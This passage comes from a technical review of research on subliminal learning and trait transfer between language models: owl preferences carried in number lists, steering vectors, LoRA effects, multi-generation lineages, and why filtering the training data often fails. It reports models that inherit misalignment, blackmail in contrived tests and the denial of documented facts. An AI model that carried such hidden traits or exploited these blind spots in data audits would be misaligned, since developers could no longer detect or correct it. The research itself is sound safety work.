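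In experiments with an image generator, much less reference data was enough to keep the classes balanced. Without any reference images, aeroplanes rose from about 10 to more than 95 per cent of the images in 20 rounds when users initially preferred them, and cats took over when users preferred cats. When reference images made up 90 per cent of the data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

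Reference data may protect a chatbot less well, because a language model can learn to behave differently on different prompts. Williams and colleagues used general safety examples for up to 75 per cent of their training data and still found little reduction in harmful therapy replies.

### When models learn from each other's selected outputs

Selection can also have unexpected effects when two models train on each other's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models, A and B, that train on a mixture of real data, unselected output and output chosen by users:

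Aₜ₊₁ = the parameters that best fit the data mixture P(Aₜ, Bₜ)
Bₜ₊₁ = the parameters that best fit the data mixture Q(Aₜ, Bₜ)

Under standard assumptions about the loss, both models settle at a single stable point if each trains on enough real data. The researchers then ask what happens to alignment, meaning how well a model's outputs match its users' preferences, when A trains on more selected output. The change in A's alignment has the same sign as

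g · (S u)

where u is the direction in which the selected data push A, g is the direction that would most improve its alignment, and the matrix S describes how the exchange between the models stretches and turns that push. More selection helps A when the result is positive and hurts it when negative. If u points closely enough towards g, relative to the distortion from S, the theory guarantees an improvement. A similar expression gives the effect on B.

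In one simulation, selection for model A improved both A and model B when the link between them was weak. When the link was strong, the selection still improved A but made B worse, even though the users chose sincerely.

A simplified version shows why. Each model is a point on a plane, and the users of both models want movement to the right. Each round, model A copies B's position, and then its users' choices move it one unit to the right. Model B copies A's position, but rotates it 60 degrees around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by c.

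The effect of A's push keeps passing between the models, turning by another 60 degrees each time B copies it. B's total movement to the right is

c · cos 60° + c² · cos 120° + c³ · cos 180° + …

When c is 0.2, the first term outweighs the later ones and B ends up 0.07 units to the right. When c is 0.9, the later terms matter more and B ends up 0.40 units to the left. A ends up to the right in both cases, by 1.07 and 0.60 units, so a developer who checked only A would conclude that the selection had worked.

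## Can a trait pass through data that shows no sign of it?

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from text that neither mentions nor displays it. This differs from training on flattering replies chosen by users, where a reader can see the flattery in the data. In the standard demonstration, a preference for owls passes from one model to another through lists of numbers. In the only experiment to follow such a trait over many generations, it lasted for ten generations but weakened.

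### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, as both teacher and student:

1. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation, told the teacher that it loved owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discarded every output that wasn't a properly formatted list. This removed 23 to 38 per cent of them, according to Vo and colleagues, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
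4. They finetuned a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, without the system prompt.
5. They asked this student 50 questions about its favourite animal.

The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version published in *Nature*. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, gave that answer 12 per cent of the time. Preferences for other animals and for trees also transferred, and traits still transferred when the teacher produced computer code or worked reasoning instead of numbers. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, only some of the animal preferences transferred.

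In a more troubling version of the experiment, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after finetuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student trained on them still began to give harmful answers. This also happened when students trained on the teacher's written reasoning about problems, even though the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned. STaR and its descendants also filter for correct answers, but this does not guarantee that the reasoning they keep is safe to train on.

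Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading examples themselves and by asking language models to find them. Neither method worked reliably. Changing the student model gave better evidence that the signal isn't an ordinary association. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers had contained a coded reference to owls, they should have affected both. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers think this is because the two models probably share an early checkpoint.

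### Why a shared starting point helps

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how numbers could carry a preference. Both weights start at zero. The model's preference for owls equals b, and some feature of the numbers it writes equals a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b to 1, which also raises the number feature to 1.

A student with the same starting weights then learns to match the teacher's numbers. The number feature depends equally on both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until a = b = 0.5. The student then writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it never trained on anything about owls. If the student's internal arrangement differed from the teacher's, its number feature might equal a − b. Matching the teacher's numbers would then lower b and reduce the student's preference for owls.

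Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. If teacher and student share their starting weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs were. A simplified case with squared error shows the reason. Let u be the small change in weights that produced the teacher, and let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the outputs on input x respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about J(x)u. With a learning rate of η, one step of imitation changes the student's weights by

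s = η · average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)u

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

u · s = η · average of ‖J(x)u‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never moves it away from the teacher. If the teacher changed by a small gradient step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step also increases its preference for owls, or at worst leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls.

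The theorem assumes that both changes are small and that the same J applies to both models, which is why it requires shared starting weights. The overlap can also be zero, if the chosen inputs don't reveal the teacher's change at all. In the main owl experiment, the teacher had a system prompt instead of altered weights and the student took many steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that experiment, though it makes the result less surprising. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, so it leaves open whether models with different starting weights can pass traits to each other.

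### A single direction in the activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that does cover system prompts. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list to them, known as a steering vector, can push the model towards a behaviour. The researchers calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

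v_teacher = average of [activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt]
v_student = average of [student's activations − original model's activations]

During training, the change in the student's activations became increasingly aligned with v_teacher, while students trained on ordinary numbers showed little alignment. Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vectors caused the transfer. When they removed v_teacher from the prompted teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. They also added v_teacher to the original model without the prompt, and the numbers it wrote transmitted the trait.

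The tests on the student gave a similar but weaker result. Adding v_student to the original model induced the trait. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the trait behaviour in the main experiments, so this one direction explains much of the effect but not all of it.

In this account, a vector for loving cats makes a model talk about cats more and has arbitrary side effects, such as a slight preference for certain digits. A filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the digits. A student model learns the vector because it helps predict the digits, so the student also acquires the love of cats. Other models represent cats differently, so the same digits don't lead them to the same vector.

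The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the better an animal's vector could steer the original model, the more strongly students acquired a preference for that animal (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs couldn't steer the model at all, and none of those preferences transferred. Students even learned random vectors, although this produced no recognisable trait.

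Most of these teachers got their trait only from a prompt, whereas in a lineage the trait is in the teacher's weights. A smaller test used a teacher finetuned to prefer cats. The effect was weaker, and the student chose cats 19.2 per cent of the time after nine passes through the data.

### Is it a side effect of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on finetuning with LoRA. The rank of a LoRA addition limits how many independent directions of change it can make to a weight matrix. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students at different ranks on 10,000 lists from a teacher model with a preference for owls. They used Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows the percentage of the students' answers that mentioned owls; the figure for the original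 model was 1.3 per cent.

| System prompt when tested | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| None | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The effect peaked at an intermediate LoRA rank, and that rank differed between animals. The effect disappeared under full finetuning, which changes all the weights. It also disappeared when the researchers changed the system prompt, apparently because the students had tied the preference to words in it. For cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA adapter only while the model processed the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else recovered very little.

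Some results from Nief and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning is only context-specific, though they call it fragile. When they moved the default prompt from the system message to the start of the user's message, the share of owl answers rose as high as 57.9 per cent. When they trained and tested students of a wolf-loving teacher with the ChatGPT prompt, 97.9 per cent of answers mentioned wolves, but the same prompt produced no such effect for owls.

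Later work contradicts the claim about LoRA. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) reports transfer at every LoRA rank and under full finetuning, given a suitable learning rate and amount of data. Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate for their finetuning, so the peak at middling ranks may partly reflect how well that learning rate suited each rank.

The other, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), used small models that had only been pretrained, mainly Pythia-160M, and found transfer under full finetuning with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). This also contradicts Blank and colleagues, who concluded that transfer in language models needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately. Nief and colleagues had also found transfer with SGD. Blank and colleagues say they could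 not reproduce the result using settings from other researchers who had succeeded with SGD.

### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting weights for a trait to pass between them. They finetuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, had them continue lists of numbers, and trained students on 10,000 filtered lists. The publicly released models that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to share them, so the researchers pretrained new ones.

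They compared thousands of students with controls trained on numbers from ordinary models. The second column gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
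| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat all the controls than would be expected by chance. A trait can therefore transfer without shared starting weights, but sharing them makes a large difference, particularly in Pythia. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

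A model's ability to pass on a preference developed separately from its ability to pick one up. Numbers generated by a Pythia-160M teacher taken partway through pretraining affected later versions of the model more than they affected a student from the same point. A developer who tests a model's data only on copies of that model could therefore underestimate its effect on a successor.

Tang and colleagues also studied distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is weaker evidence of hidden transfer, because the probabilities include those for animal names. A related test used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Excluding animal names from training in that test sharply reduced transfer between copies of the same model but did not eliminate it.

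### Which of these claims conflict?

The main experiments on full finetuning differed in several ways besides their conclusions.

| Study | Models | Source of the teacher's trait | Result of full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | System prompt | No transfer |
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model | System prompt | No transfer |
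| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M, pretrained only | Finetuning | Transfer |

Counterexamples show that LoRA, adaptive optimizers and shared starting weights aren't necessary in general for a trait to pass through data that shows no sign of it. But the counterexample using full finetuning with SGD comes from a model with only 160 million parameters, and transfer failed in some experiments with larger chat models. The most likely explanation is that LoRA makes transfer easier to obtain at ordinary settings. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its finetuning service works, so outside researchers can't tell whether the strong results with GPT-4.1 nano depended on LoRA.

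The result for different starting weights conflicts with Cloud and colleagues' statement that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, but not with their theorem, which doesn't rule out other ways for a trait to transfer. Most of the effects between different Pythia models were small enough that Cloud and colleagues' experiments could have missed them.

The steering-vector account is compatible with much of the evidence on LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, the strongest single component of the LoRA update could reproduce most of the effect. Blank and colleagues found much the same with a single vector. It is less clear whether the account can predict which traits will transfer. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, steering strength no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for how strongly the teacher expressed the preference, which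 is easier to measure.

Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only how often it used each number. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia but 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. When earlier researchers working with larger chat models shuffled numbers between the teacher's responses, most of the transfer disappeared, even though shuffling keeps the frequencies the same. Frequencies seem to be enough in some models, while others depend more on the order of the numbers.

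Nief and colleagues' least disputed finding is that the system prompt is important, though this applies only to chat models. They found no transfer in Qwen when they removed the standard markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Pretrained models such as Pythia never use those markers and still showed transfer.

### Faithful paraphrases

Developers train models on text that a model has rewritten more often than on lists of random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether wording could carry a preference when the meaning stays fixed. They asked animal-loving versions of GPT-4.1 nano to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal. They then trained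 student models on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls. The owl result could be due to chance.

Next, the teachers paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. Preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points and preference for eagles by 12.8. Frequent mention of the animals can't explain this, because a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect. A further check found that the paraphrases softened the insults in only 0.3 per cent of the dolphin sentences and 0.1 per cent of the eagle ones. No people checked the paraphrases systematically, so some may have changed the meaning in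 subtler ways.

Blank and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in an open model. A preference for tigers passed to Llama-3.1-8B through paraphrased instructions and answers, and again a single vector accounted for much of it. Nief and colleagues had seen almost no transfer through numbers in that model, so a model that doesn't pick up a trait from numbers may still pick it up from other data.

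### When the student learns a neighbouring trait

A student can also acquire a trait related to the teacher's without acquiring the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how teachers with one trait, z, affected every other trait, z′, of the same kind:

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the student gives answer z′ before and after training. The researchers compared 30 colours, 30 cities or 30 animals at a time, using five open models and several kinds of training data. In one case, a teacher with a preference for emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

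In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait gained the most about 25 per cent of the time, well above the 3 per cent expected if all 30 traits were equally likely to come first. The data does carry the teacher's trait, but imprecisely, and the effect tends to spread to similar traits, such as colours of a similar hue or animals of a similar kind.

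This blurring makes a trait harder to track across successive models. A test that counts only owls would show the trait weakening if the preference shifted to hawks, and a test for one form of flattery could miss a related one. Nief and colleagues saw a similar shift in student models, which often named the wolverine when their teachers preferred wolves.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues extended the experiment beyond one generation of models. They finetuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs that all named the owl. Each teacher produced 30,000 number lists, and a filter kept only those containing nothing but digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on every surviving list and then wrote the lists for the next generation. Only the three teachers were finetuned on text about owls.

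At each generation, the researchers gave the model 20 new prompts that asked it to choose an animal, ran each prompt three times, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. None of the original model's 300 answers mentioned owls.

| Lineage | Teacher's lists that passed the filter | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 65.7% | 100% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
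| Seed 2 | 96.5% | 100% | 58.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Seed 7 | 86.7% | 100% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Average | 83.0% | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% | 0% |

The rate fell almost as much in the first step as might be expected over several steps of decay. Over the next nine steps it fell more slowly, losing an average of about 10 per cent of its remaining value each time. The toy model with two weights suggests why. Its first student keeps only the half of the teacher's change that affects the numbers. That student writes the same numbers as the teacher, so the next one also ends up at a = b = 0.5 and loses nothing more. Real students imitate imperfectly, which may account for the continuing decline.

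Some of the decline may also come from a shift to other animals. Of 360 answers from generations five and ten, 12 expressed a preference for a different species, compared with none of 960 answers from comparison models, including the teachers and the first generation.

#### Measuring a preference that doesn't show

Vo and colleagues also built an activation probe to measure the trait inside the models. For each teacher r, they averaged its difference from the original model over a separate set of 20 prompts about choosing animals:

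d_r = average of [h(teacher r, q) − h(base, q)]

Here h is the list of activations at one layer when the model reaches the end of prompt q, and the base is the original model. To score a lineage, they added the vectors from the other two teachers and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction v, which can't reflect quirks of the lineage's own teacher. The score of model M on a test prompt is

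π(M, q) = v · [h(M, q) − h(base, q)]

The score measures how far the model has moved from the original in the direction shared by the owl-loving teachers. At generation ten, students retained an average of 57.5 per cent of the teacher's score in layer 24 of the model's 28, although only 21.1 per cent of answers mentioned owls.

The gap was widest without the system prompt. The generation-ten students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their probe scores stayed positive on every prompt, at roughly a quarter of their teachers' level. The teachers mentioned owls in 75 to 87 per cent of answers without the system prompt, so the test could detect the preference. The students' expression of the preference seems to depend on the system prompt they trained with, as in Nief and colleagues' experiments.

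A positive score doesn't prove that a model has a hidden preference for owls, because a decoy direction, calculated from two sets of prompts about dolphins, also gave positive scores. Vo and colleagues ran a steering test to check. They took the average difference between each generation-ten student and the original model, then added it to the original model's activations as it wrote. With no system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of answers. The same procedure with students from two control lineages, one with no planted trait and one in which transfer had failed, produced no mentions of owls.

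The steering test shows that ten generations of number lists still carried something specific to owls. It is less clear how much of it remains active in a student without the system prompt, because the researchers measured the students' difference with the default prompt in place and applied a push almost as large as the layer's typical activations. The probe also needs access to the original teachers, which limits its use as a general audit.

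#### How the lineages were chosen

These rates come from lineages in which transfer was likely. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers with the same recipe and different random seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. The researchers had chosen seed 0 in advance and picked seeds 2 and 7 because so many of those teachers' lists passed.

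The amount of data made a large difference. The teacher with the lowest share left only 444 usable lists, and its lineage did not acquire the preference. When the researchers cut seed 0's data to 444 lists, owl answers in the first generation fell from 36.7 to 3.9 per cent on an earlier set of prompts, close to the original model's 2.5 per cent. The results therefore show how the trait fades after it passes the first step with plenty of data, but not how often a randomly chosen teacher would start such a lineage. The choice of seeds probably didn't create the slow decay, since seed 0 ended at 20.0 per cent, close to the average.

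### Persistence without growth

None of the three lineages ended with a stronger preference than its first student, although the drop to about 56 per cent left plenty of room for growth. This fits the theory of copying with restarts.

Ten generations are too few to show where the decline ends. A curve that levels off at 23 per cent fits the owl answers slightly better than one that falls to zero, but the data are too noisy to decide between them. The probe scores fell more and more slowly. If that pattern continued, they would still be at 45 per cent of the teachers' level after 100 generations.

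Selection can also offset slow decay more easily. After the first step, the trait's frequency in these lineages fell by about 10 per cent each round. For a rare trait, the selection equation with many candidates implies that a reward advantage of only about 0.11 would offset that loss. A judge who sees only number lists can't favour owls, but a real pipeline also includes data in which the trait is visible. Vo and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with continual preference training, the setting in which Roe and colleagues' planted traits grew most reliably.

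## Does filtering the training data remove an unwanted trait?

A student model often acquires a trait even after a strict filter has removed the training examples that show it. In the few direct comparisons, replacing those examples with another model's responses has worked better than deleting them. Deletion would be enough if students only copied the frequencies in their data. For example, if 10 of every 100 responses flattered the user and a filter removed nine of them, one flattering response would remain among 91, and the student would flatter about 1 per cent of the time. But experiments on subliminal learning have shown that students can also learn traits that their data don't visibly show, and much the same problem appears with ordinary post-training data.

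### What a filter can detect

A keyword filter deletes text that contains listed words. It takes little compute, but its breadth is hard to set. A search for the letters "cat" also matches "category" and "scatter", while a search for the whole word "bear" misses "bearish", which a model may write as the token for "bear" plus a suffix. Tang and colleagues used a larger model to check the text that passed their keyword filter. It classified 0.29 per cent of passages from students of animal-loving teachers as still referring to the animal, compared with 0.09 per cent in control runs.

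A classifier or model judge evaluates the whole response, so it can detect flattery that doesn't depend on particular words. But it checks only for what its instructions describe, and someone has to decide how mild an example must be to be safe to keep.

Topic filters delete every prompt on a subject, whatever the response says, so they don't need to detect the trait. But the developer has to guess which subjects matter. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat finetuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers, and the models' views shifted on subjects far from economics. Finetuning on questions about music, with answers such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect. A filter for political topics would probably keep the music questions.

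Developers can also score examples using a model's activations or gradients. A probe checks whether a document produces activations similar to those produced by text with the trait, and gradient-based attribution estimates how much training on each document contributes to a behaviour. In principle, these methods can flag documents that look harmless to a reader.

### Swapping the responses

SFT data seemed a promising place to remove unwanted traits from Gemini, Google's family of models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that versions with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests, though the researchers caution that this may not be true of other models. But when they tried filtering the SFT data, it worked "surprisingly poorly". In June 2026, Google DeepMind published an informal study of the reasons, using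 three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Negative emotion.** A tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a second model rates its distress from 0 to 10.
- **Doubt about the date.** The model summarises documents dated 2026. The score is how often it doubts that the year really is 2026.
- **Blackmail.** In a contrived test, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The score is how often it does so.

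The researchers compared Gemini's training pipeline with that of Olmo 3, an open model that showed none of these traits after SFT, though it may not have been capable enough to attempt blackmail. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and used four sets of responses to them. The original set was written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

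Blackmail and doubt about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the student trained on the original Olmo responses. The results with Kimi and GLM followed the same pattern. Because the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the responses. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference.

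They then looked for small groups of prompts that might be responsible, and found 734 where either the Gemini or the Olmo response mentioned a date and 540 where either response involved roleplay. The first group controlled doubt about the date, and the second controlled blackmail.

| Responses to the suspect prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
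| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, because the prompts were deleted | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Gemini's responses to just 5 to 8 per cent of the prompts were enough to produce each trait. If the researchers had tried only deletion, they would have concluded that these prompts didn't matter.

Blackmail was particularly easy to transfer. Training on Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, chosen because one of the models had refused to answer them, was enough to increase it. Almost every group of prompts tested affected blackmail, but only the prompts about dates had an unexpectedly large effect on doubt about the date.

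### Which explanations survive

Google DeepMind began with seven reasons why filtering might fail. The swaps make some of them much less likely, at least for blackmail and doubt about the date.

| Possible reason | Status after the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild examples get past the filter, and the student generalises from them | Still plausible |
| The remaining responses suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait | Still plausible |
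| Subliminal learning | Less likely |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it knows about Gemini from pretraining | Less likely in its simple form |
| The prompts don't cover the relevant situations, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining | Unlikely for blackmail and date doubt, unresolved for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Unlikely for blackmail and date doubt, unresolved for negative emotion |
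| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Ruled out for blackmail and date doubt |

The argument against subliminal learning is that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, but Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different starting weights, which weakens that argument. It also seems doubtful that the student simply adopts a general Gemini identity, since a single cause should have affected the three traits in similar ways.

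When the two sets of responses were mixed at random, doubt about the date rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, as it would if many examples each contributed a little. Blackmail rose with fewer Gemini responses, though the results were noisier. These findings fit both of the explanations that remain plausible, so the experiment can't show which is correct.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

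In July 2026, an independent researcher reproduced the main pattern with open models, using 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo data. The teacher and student always came from different model families, which makes subliminal learning less likely.

The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every test. Training on its responses raised the blackmail rate of the student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, from 4.7 to 25.8 per cent. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay did not lower the rate, which was 26.2 per cent. When Qwen3.5-9B rewrote the responses to those prompts instead, the rate fell to 8.7 per cent, still well above Qwen's own 2 per cent.

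A simple calculation shows how the same prompts can matter so much in one test and so little in the other. Suppose the student's blackmail rate is a weighted average of what it learns from roleplay responses, a, and what it learns from everything else, b:

rate = w · a + (1 − w) · b

Suppose the student's blackmail rate is a weighted average of the rate that the roleplay responses would produce and the rate that the other responses would produce. Deleting the roleplay responses leaves only the others, so their rate is 26.2 per cent. The unfiltered rate is almost the same, so the roleplay responses must have a similar rate, which is why deleting them changes little. If rewriting them lowers their rate to Qwen's 2 per cent, then a final rate of 8.7 per cent implies that they have about 72 per cent of the influence on blackmail, though roleplay prompts make up only 4 per cent of the data. Real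 training isn't a simple average, but the calculation shows how examples can have a large influence even when deleting them changes little.

In the censorship test, the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts it was asked about on subjects such as Tiananmen. The filter had even less to remove in this test, as a classifier found and deleted only four sensitive responses about China among the 20,000. Training on the rest still raised the share of facts that the student, Llama-3.2-3B, denied from about 1 per cent to about 35 per cent. Adding 660 questions about China with Qwen's answers raised the figure to 48 per cent, while adding the same questions with answers from a more honest model, Gemma 3 27B, reduced it to about 5 per cent.

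One researcher used a judge to delete every exchange that scored at least 1 out of 10 for negative emotion, which removed about a twentieth of the data. The student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, still showed more distress than a control student trained on responses from Llama. Combining several judges doubled the deletions but lowered the average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the distress that transferred was mild. The researcher also deleted every response that mentioned Google or Gemma. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much distress, which is evidence against the idea that it was imitating what it had read about Gemma.

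Blackmail did not transfer to two smaller students, one of which could barely follow the scenario. Nemotron had also already been post-trained, unlike the pretrained students in the other tests.

These experiments each cover one round of training, from one model to a different one, so they test transfer rather than growth. In the Google DeepMind study, students tended to score higher than their teachers on blackmail. This could be the start of amplification, but the student model, Gemini 3 Flash, may be more prone to blackmail than the models that taught it. To test whether the trait grows, researchers would have to use the student to generate the next training set and repeat the process.

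### When deletion works

A filter can work very well when a trait comes from one identifiable source. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour well beyond financial advice. Each filter then deleted the 6,000 documents it ranked as most responsible for the misalignment.

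| Filter | Risky documents deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Gradient-based attribution | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The filters' success depended on more than how many risky documents they found. The probe left 1,417 of them in the data and still removed most of the misalignment. The gradient-based method found more of them than the activation method, yet the model trained on the data it filtered misbehaved about twice as often.

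The same filters worked much less well on behaviours that appeared during normal post-training. Rosser and Lee finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with LoRA on 25,000 documents from its SFT data. They studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each, they deleted the 10 or 25 per cent of documents that a filter ranked highest, then retrained the model. Except for refusal of harmful requests, this generally worked no better than deleting documents at random.

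Only about 0.2 per cent of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", but deleting 10 per cent of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Editing the documents to remove bold markers also didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text, although a reader who quickly repeated the test reported that removing bold from the right documents did help.

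One likely explanation is that the model had already learned these habits. Before SFT, Olmo 3 goes through midtraining, which includes reasoning traces and instruction-following data. Finetuning may then bring the habits out by making the model behave more like an assistant. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours but didn't increase refusal. Adding back the documents that the judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal restored it. When Rosser and Lee started from a version of Olmo without midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings.

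Their experiment used about 1 per cent of the SFT data and trained only a LoRA adapter, so filtering the data for a full training run might have a different effect. The result also suggests that developers may need to filter data from earlier stages of training. There is evidence that this can work for dangerous knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering pretraining data can build safeguards that resist tampering, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that removing individual tokens becomes more effective as models grow. Knowledge is probably easier to filter out than a manner of speaking, because a model can't readily reconstruct a missing technical fact from unrelated conversations.

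### When choosing data creates a preference

A filter can also add a trait by selecting which examples remain. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), filters deleted 84, 39 and 68 per cent of the output of teachers with an unsafe bias, but almost nothing from control teachers. Only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 original prompts survived. The mix of surviving prompts might have carried information about the trait even if each remaining example looked harmless, though the study doesn't establish that this happened. The trait still transferred in larger models whose filters kept most of the data, so heavy selection can't be the only cause.

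Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, showed that selection alone can be enough. Their training data had no teacher at all. A computer generated replies made of random numbers between 0 and 999, and the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict them. Then they estimated how training on each number would affect the model's tendency to name the elephant as its favourite animal:

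sᵢ = g_elephant · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the direction in which training on number i moves the weights, and g_elephant is the direction that makes "elephant" more likely compared with other animals. A positive sᵢ means training on the number pushes the model towards elephants. Across random data, the positive and negative pushes roughly cancel. If four numbers have pushes of +2, +1, −1 and −2, their sum is zero, but ignoring the −2 leaves a total of +2.

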